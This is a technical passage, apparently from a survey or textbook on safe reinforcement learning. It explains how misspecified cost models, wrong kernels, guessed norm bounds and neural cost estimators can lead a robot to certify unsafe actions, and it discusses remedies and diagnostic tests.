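In the two-feature example, the hospital robot estimated a cost of 0.4 × speed + 0.6 × closeness from 100 readings in an empty corridor and 45 near a patient, and then certified driving past a patient, at (0.5, 0.5), with an upper bound just under the limit of 0.6. Now suppose that speed is more dangerous near people, so that the true cost is

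$$c=0.4\,x+0.6\,y+0.8\,xy,$$

where $x$ is speed and $y$ is closeness. (The formula is meant for moderate values, since at full speed right beside a person it would exceed 1.) One of the two features was zero in every reading, so the last term was zero as well, and the linear model fits the data perfectly apart from noise. But driving past the patient costs 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the robot breaks the limit.

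More data of the same kind makes this worse. With 10,000 readings of each safe action, the upper bound falls to 0.509, so the robot becomes more certain of a wrong number. The mistake also takes longer to correct. Suppose the robot starts driving past patients and gets readings that average 0.7. The regression fits the old and new readings with the same two weights, so its estimate for driving past patients falls between the old prediction and 0.7. After 145 old readings, the robot has only just enough data to certify the action, so a single new reading of 0.7 pushes the upper bound back over the limit. After 20,000 old readings, the robot would drive past patients about 4,400 times before the upper bound rose above 0.6.

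If the designer includes speed × closeness as a feature, the margin for the untried action is about 1.4, which is far too wide to certify the action as safe. If the designer leaves the feature out, the calculation also leaves out the uncertainty about its weight.

### Allowing for a bounded error

The usual way to relax the linear cost model is to assume that it is nearly right everywhere:

$$c(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\gamma\rangle+e(s,a),\qquad |e(s,a)|\le\eta .$$

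Unlike noise, the error $e$ is the same every time the agent measures the same pair, so repeating a reading doesn't average it out. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, show for rewards that such errors can increase the factor $\beta$ in the margin by $\eta\sqrt n$ after $n$ readings. The cost of the new pair can differ from its own linear part by another $\eta$, so a valid upper cost bound is

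$$\bar c(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\hat\gamma\rangle+\big(\beta+\eta\sqrt n\big)\|\phi(s,a)\|_{A^{-1}}+\eta .$$

In the interaction example, a linear model with weights of 0.53 and 0.73 comes within 0.067 of the true cost for all three actions. If the robot knows that $\eta$ is 0.067, its upper bound for driving past a patient is 0.81 after the 145 readings, so it correctly doesn't certify the action. As the robot takes more readings, divided equally between the two safe actions, the bound falls towards the true cost of 0.7.

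This protection also means the robot can never certify the action when it is safe. If the cost were linear after all, driving past a patient would have a cost of only 0.5. But the readings from the other two safe actions would look the same as before, so a robot that allows for the same $\eta$ would still never certify it.

The term $\eta\sqrt n$ also grows when the robot collects readings it doesn't need. With 10,000 corridor readings instead of 100, the part of the margin due to $\eta\sqrt n$ rises from 0.14 to 1.0, even though the errors can't distort the estimate any more than before. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by using a reading in the regression only if the agent is still uncertain about the action it measured.

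The number of features matters even without noise. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show that least squares on a nearly G-optimal design can be off by up to

$$\eta\,\big(1+\sqrt{2d}\big)$$

for some action. That is $3\eta$ for two features and $11\eta$ for fifty, so a model with fifty features that is accurate to within 0.02 could still underestimate a cost by 0.22. A better algorithm can't avoid this in general. For some feature maps, reducing the error to near $\eta$ requires measuring a number of actions that grows exponentially with $d$. Extra features usually make $\eta$ smaller, but they reduce the worst-case error only if $\eta$ shrinks faster than $\sqrt d$ grows.

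All these bounds require a value for $\eta$. If it is known, the confidence intervals can include it directly, as *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) notes for an algorithm that learns rewards. If it is unknown, the resulting error term is unavoidable without prior knowledge, according to *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025). The robot can't estimate $\eta$ from its safe readings, since a linear model fits them perfectly.

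An agent that only maximizes reward doesn't need to know $\eta$ in advance. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that adapts to it, with regret over $T$ rounds of order $d\sqrt T+\eta\sqrt d\,T$. With five features and $\eta=0.05$, the bound on average regret per round approaches about 0.11, ignoring constants. The agent adapts by trying actions and observing the results, so with a safety cost it would have to break the limit to find out that its model was wrong.

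### Wrong kernels and guessed norm bounds

A Gaussian process doesn't need a list of features, but its kernel encodes an equally strong assumption about which states are similar. In the earlier example with a length-scale of 5 metres, one good reading let the robot certify everything within 3.9 metres as safe. If the true length-scale is 2.5 metres, the robot should certify only places within half that distance. At 3.9 metres, the wrong model gives a 2% chance that the place is unsafe, when the correct figure is 28%.

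The safety guarantee also requires a bound on the function's RKHS norm. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when this bound is a guess. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of a system, such as a controller, in as few trials as possible. SafeOpt, its best-known safe version, tries only settings that it has certified as safe with a Gaussian process. Each trial measures the whole system's performance, so the result depends on both the dynamics and how the user scores safety.

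As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt used a rule of thumb for the width of the margin. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a random function with a norm of 10.

| How SafeOpt set its margin | Runs with a violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| From theory, with a norm bound of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| From theory, with the true norm of 10 | 0 |

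The permitted failure rate in the theoretical versions was 1%, or 100 runs, so the wrong norm bound led to 13 times as many failures as permitted. The test was also easy, because the algorithm had the right kernel and length-scale. In practice, users often adjust the length-scale as data come in, and a wrong length-scale can exclude the true function from the assumed class even when the type of kernel is right.

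A very large norm bound would make the agent too cautious, and it isn't clear what "very large" would mean. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to express the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about typical engineering knowledge.

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution, LoSBO, uses the Lipschitz rule from the section on untried states, instead of the Gaussian process, to decide which points are safe. The rule needs only the largest possible measurement error and a bound $L$ on how fast safety can change. If both are right, the agent is certain never to break the safety limit. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to decide where to measure, so a bad kernel can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. LoSBO isn't guaranteed to explore well,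 although Fiedler and colleagues didn't see it fail in their experiments.

This rule would also have protected the hospital robot. Within the range of the example, the true cost changes by at most 1.3 per unit of distance between feature vectors. Ignoring measurement error, the reading of 0.3 near a patient means that driving past could have a cost of up to 0.95. The robot would therefore have to speed up in small steps, and the readings along the way would show the interaction. The engineer still has to know $L$ beforehand, and estimating it from data requires measurements that must also be safe.

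*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the norm from data. At every step, the algorithm generates random functions that agree with the readings so far and takes one of the largest of their norms as its bound. It never lowers the bound. With 93 random functions, the paper's theorem gives 95% confidence that the bound is high enough with probability at least 95%. The method led to safe policies on physics simulators and a real inverted pendulum.

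The theorem depends on the strong assumption that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. A safety function with a narrow danger zone between two readings could have a much larger norm than any function the algorithm generates. Tokmak and colleagues still assume that the kernel is right.

### Two kinds of cost network

A neural network learns its own features, so nobody has to think of speed × closeness in advance. Researchers use such networks to estimate two different quantities. A cost network estimates the immediate cost $c(s,a)$, which doesn't depend on the dynamics, as in the methods that learn from safety labels. A cost critic estimates the expected future cost of taking an action and then following the current policy. This quantity depends on the cost, the dynamics and the policy, so the critic becomes out of date when the policy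 changes. Fitted Q evaluation, from the previous section, produces a cost critic.

Both kinds of network tend to underestimate rare costs. If one in 1,000 passes through a doorway ends in a collision, a log of 1,000 passes has a 37% chance of containing no collisions. A network that perfectly fits such a log predicts a cost of zero.

Optimisation steers the agent towards such underestimates, as in the first section. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a state has 20 available actions, each with a true cost of 0.6. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, there is a 97% chance that at least one of these unsafe actions appears to be within the limit. In a critic, the error can spread to earlier steps, because the training target for each step includes the critic's own estimate for the next action. If the policy picked that action because the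 estimate was too low, the target is too low as well.

A network also estimates costs in unfamiliar states, but without the uncertainty margin that grows in a linear model or a Gaussian process. If nearly all costs in the training data are zero, the network's estimate for a new state may well be close to zero too. These problems are most severe early in training, when, as Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2024) point out in *GenSafe*, there is usually too little data to approximate the cost accurately.

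Networks can also overestimate danger. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross an island on a grid without stepping into the water. After some early penalties, the agent rated every state as bad and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When the researchers gave it the distance to the nearest water as an additional input, it learned to tell risky squares from safe ones and reached the goal.

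### Remedies that learn the cost

A common remedy for uncertain networks is to train an ensemble of them, from different starting points or on different samples of the data, and use either the highest of their cost estimates or the average plus a multiple of their spread. This helps where the data leave room for disagreement, but not if all members share the same wrong assumption. In the interaction example, linear models fitted to resampled versions of the 145 readings would predict costs of around 0.5 for driving past a patient, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, although the true cost is 0.7, which is 11 standard deviations away.

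Conservative safety critics (Bharadhwaj et al., 2020) deliberately overestimate the probability of a future failure and block actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold. On two navigation tasks, Mani and colleagues found that this method kept to its constraint better than another method that reuses old data, but performed worse at the tasks.

Mani and colleagues' own method trains a steps-to-cost network, which predicts how many steps remain before the agent incurs a cost. After each episode, the method labels every state with the number of steps until the next unsafe state, up to a fixed horizon. The network learns a probability distribution over these numbers for each state. The agent receives this distribution as an extra input, and the method doesn't block any actions. The labels depend on the cost, the dynamics and the agent's past behaviour. The network learns from data collected under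 many earlier policies, so its predictions cover more of the state space than if it learned only from the current policy's data.

Mani and colleagues added the network to four existing algorithms. The table shows averages over five random seeds, first without the network and then with it.

| Algorithm | Turning a pen in a robot hand: times dropped | Driving: total cost | Point Goal: cost per 100 steps |
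|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 → 4,797 | 2,715 → 1,997 | 1.61 → 1.49 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 → 5,311 | 2,471 → 2,001 | 1.09 → 1.07 |
| Sauté RL | 9,100 → 6,316 | 10,170 → 8,682 | 1.08 → 1.05 |
| CRPO | 5,752 → 4,626 | 2,966 → 2,889 | 1.58 → 1.51 |

The agents dropped the pen 20% to 31% less often and also did better at the task. On Point Goal, the cost fell much less. The limit there was 10 per episode, or 1.0 per 100 steps if an episode has 1,000 steps, so all eight agents exceeded it on average during training. For CPO, the cost fell by 7%. The study reports a reduction of about 20%, but this figure fits only the excess over 1.0, which fell from 0.61 to 0.49.

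The labels also depend on the agent's experience, so if no episode has yet ended badly after a certain state, the network learns to classify that state as safe. Mani and colleagues mention a related weakness with long one-way tracks that lead to danger. The agent cannot escape once it enters, but the start of the track counts as safe because the danger is many steps away. When they trained the network on one navigation task and used it unchanged on another, the agent learned faster at first but ended up performing worse than an agent whose network was trained on the new task, because the unsafe states were distributed differently.

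To cope with scarce data, GenSafe compresses the state into a few numbers, groups similar state-action pairs and estimates the cost of each group from the data collected so far. Before the agent acts, GenSafe checks the proposed action against estimates of immediate and future cost, and changes the action if necessary. It runs on top of other algorithms and needs no data from before training. Zhou and colleagues report that it improved safety on several benchmarks, particularly early in training.

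GenSafe assumes that state-action pairs in the same group are about equally safe, which is again an assumption about features. Suppose the compression keeps the robot's speed but drops its distance from people. Ninety passes along an empty corridor, each with a cost of 0.2, and ten passes by a patient, each with a cost of 0.7, would then fall into the same group. Their average cost would be 0.25, and GenSafe would treat both actions as safe.

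### Remedies that learn only the dynamics

Some methods with names like "adaptive" or "safe" learning don't estimate the immediate cost. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) considers robots whose dynamics depend on something they can't observe, such as friction. The method is given the cost, which is 1 if the next state breaks a known safety condition and 0 otherwise.

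Before use, the researchers train a set of neural networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$ that serve as building blocks for the dynamics. While the robot moves, least squares finds the combination

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^k b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

that best fits its recent transitions, so the robot can adapt to a slippery floor without retraining. A shield then predicts the result of several possible actions and removes those that would come too close to danger. It sets the safety margin by conformal prediction, which uses the size of past prediction errors. In the basic version, with 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. This is valid if future errors resemble past ones, and the shield uses an adaptive version for changing conditions.

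Kwon and colleagues' method balanced reward and safety better than the alternatives on simulated robots, including some with dynamics not seen in training. The policy also learns from a cost critic during training, but the shield relies on the given safety condition. If that condition contained only the linear cost of driving past a patient, the shield could predict the robot's movements perfectly and still let it pass.

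*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which checks each policy against a random sample of dynamics models, also takes the cost as given. Its theorem requires a known kernel and norm bound $B$, this time for the dynamics. With two state variables and a 5% chance of failure, the required number of samples is at least 160 for $B=2$ and at least 24,000 for $B=3$. Setting $B$ high to be safe therefore takes far more computation, but the guarantee doesn't hold if $B$ is too low. For larger problems, the method replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

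### Tests that can expose a wrong model

The standard check in machine learning is to hold back some of the data and test how well the model predicts them. This would not have helped the hospital robot, because if it held back 30 of its 145 readings, they would come from the same two actions as the rest, and the linear model would predict them as well as the noise permits.

A better test uses feature combinations absent from the training data. At (0.4, 0.4), the linear model predicts a cost of 0.40, but the true cost is 0.528, still within the limit of 0.6. Ten readings there would reveal the difference, which is more than three times the standard error. However, the robot must rely on the model it is testing to judge whether those readings are safe. It could start more cautiously at (0.2, 0.2), but the interaction is only a quarter as large there, so detecting it as clearly would take at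 least 16 times as many readings.

The designer must also guess which combinations of features to test. With 20 features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so testing each one ten times would take 13,300 readings. Knowledge of the task can shorten the list, and an obvious place to start is with combinations that the new policy would use often but that are missing from the data.

Held-out readings should also include many near the limit, where a small error changes the decision. If only 10 of 1,000 test readings are near the limit and the model underestimates each by 0.5, this adds just 0.005 to the average error. A more informative test is to randomly sample actions the model has certified as safe and count how many are unsafe. If 300 sampled actions are all safe, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of the certified actions are unsafe.

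Even this result applies to a certified action chosen at random, while the agent chooses the one with the most reward. Lattimore and colleagues point out the same difference for linear models. When test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error is of order $d/n+\eta^2$, without the extra factor of $d$ that can appear in the worst case. Good average accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a large error for the action the agent takes.

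While working, the robot can compare each new reading with the prediction. In the case where the regression needed about 4,400 violations to withdraw the certificate, the average error over ten passes would already be 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.03, so a separate check on the errors would stop the robot after a few violations instead of thousands. Zhang and colleagues report that Ghosh and colleagues built a test of this kind into a bandit algorithm in 2017. If the data contradict the linear model, the algorithm drops it and learns about each action separately. A robot under a per-step limit would then lose every certificate for an action it hasn't tried.
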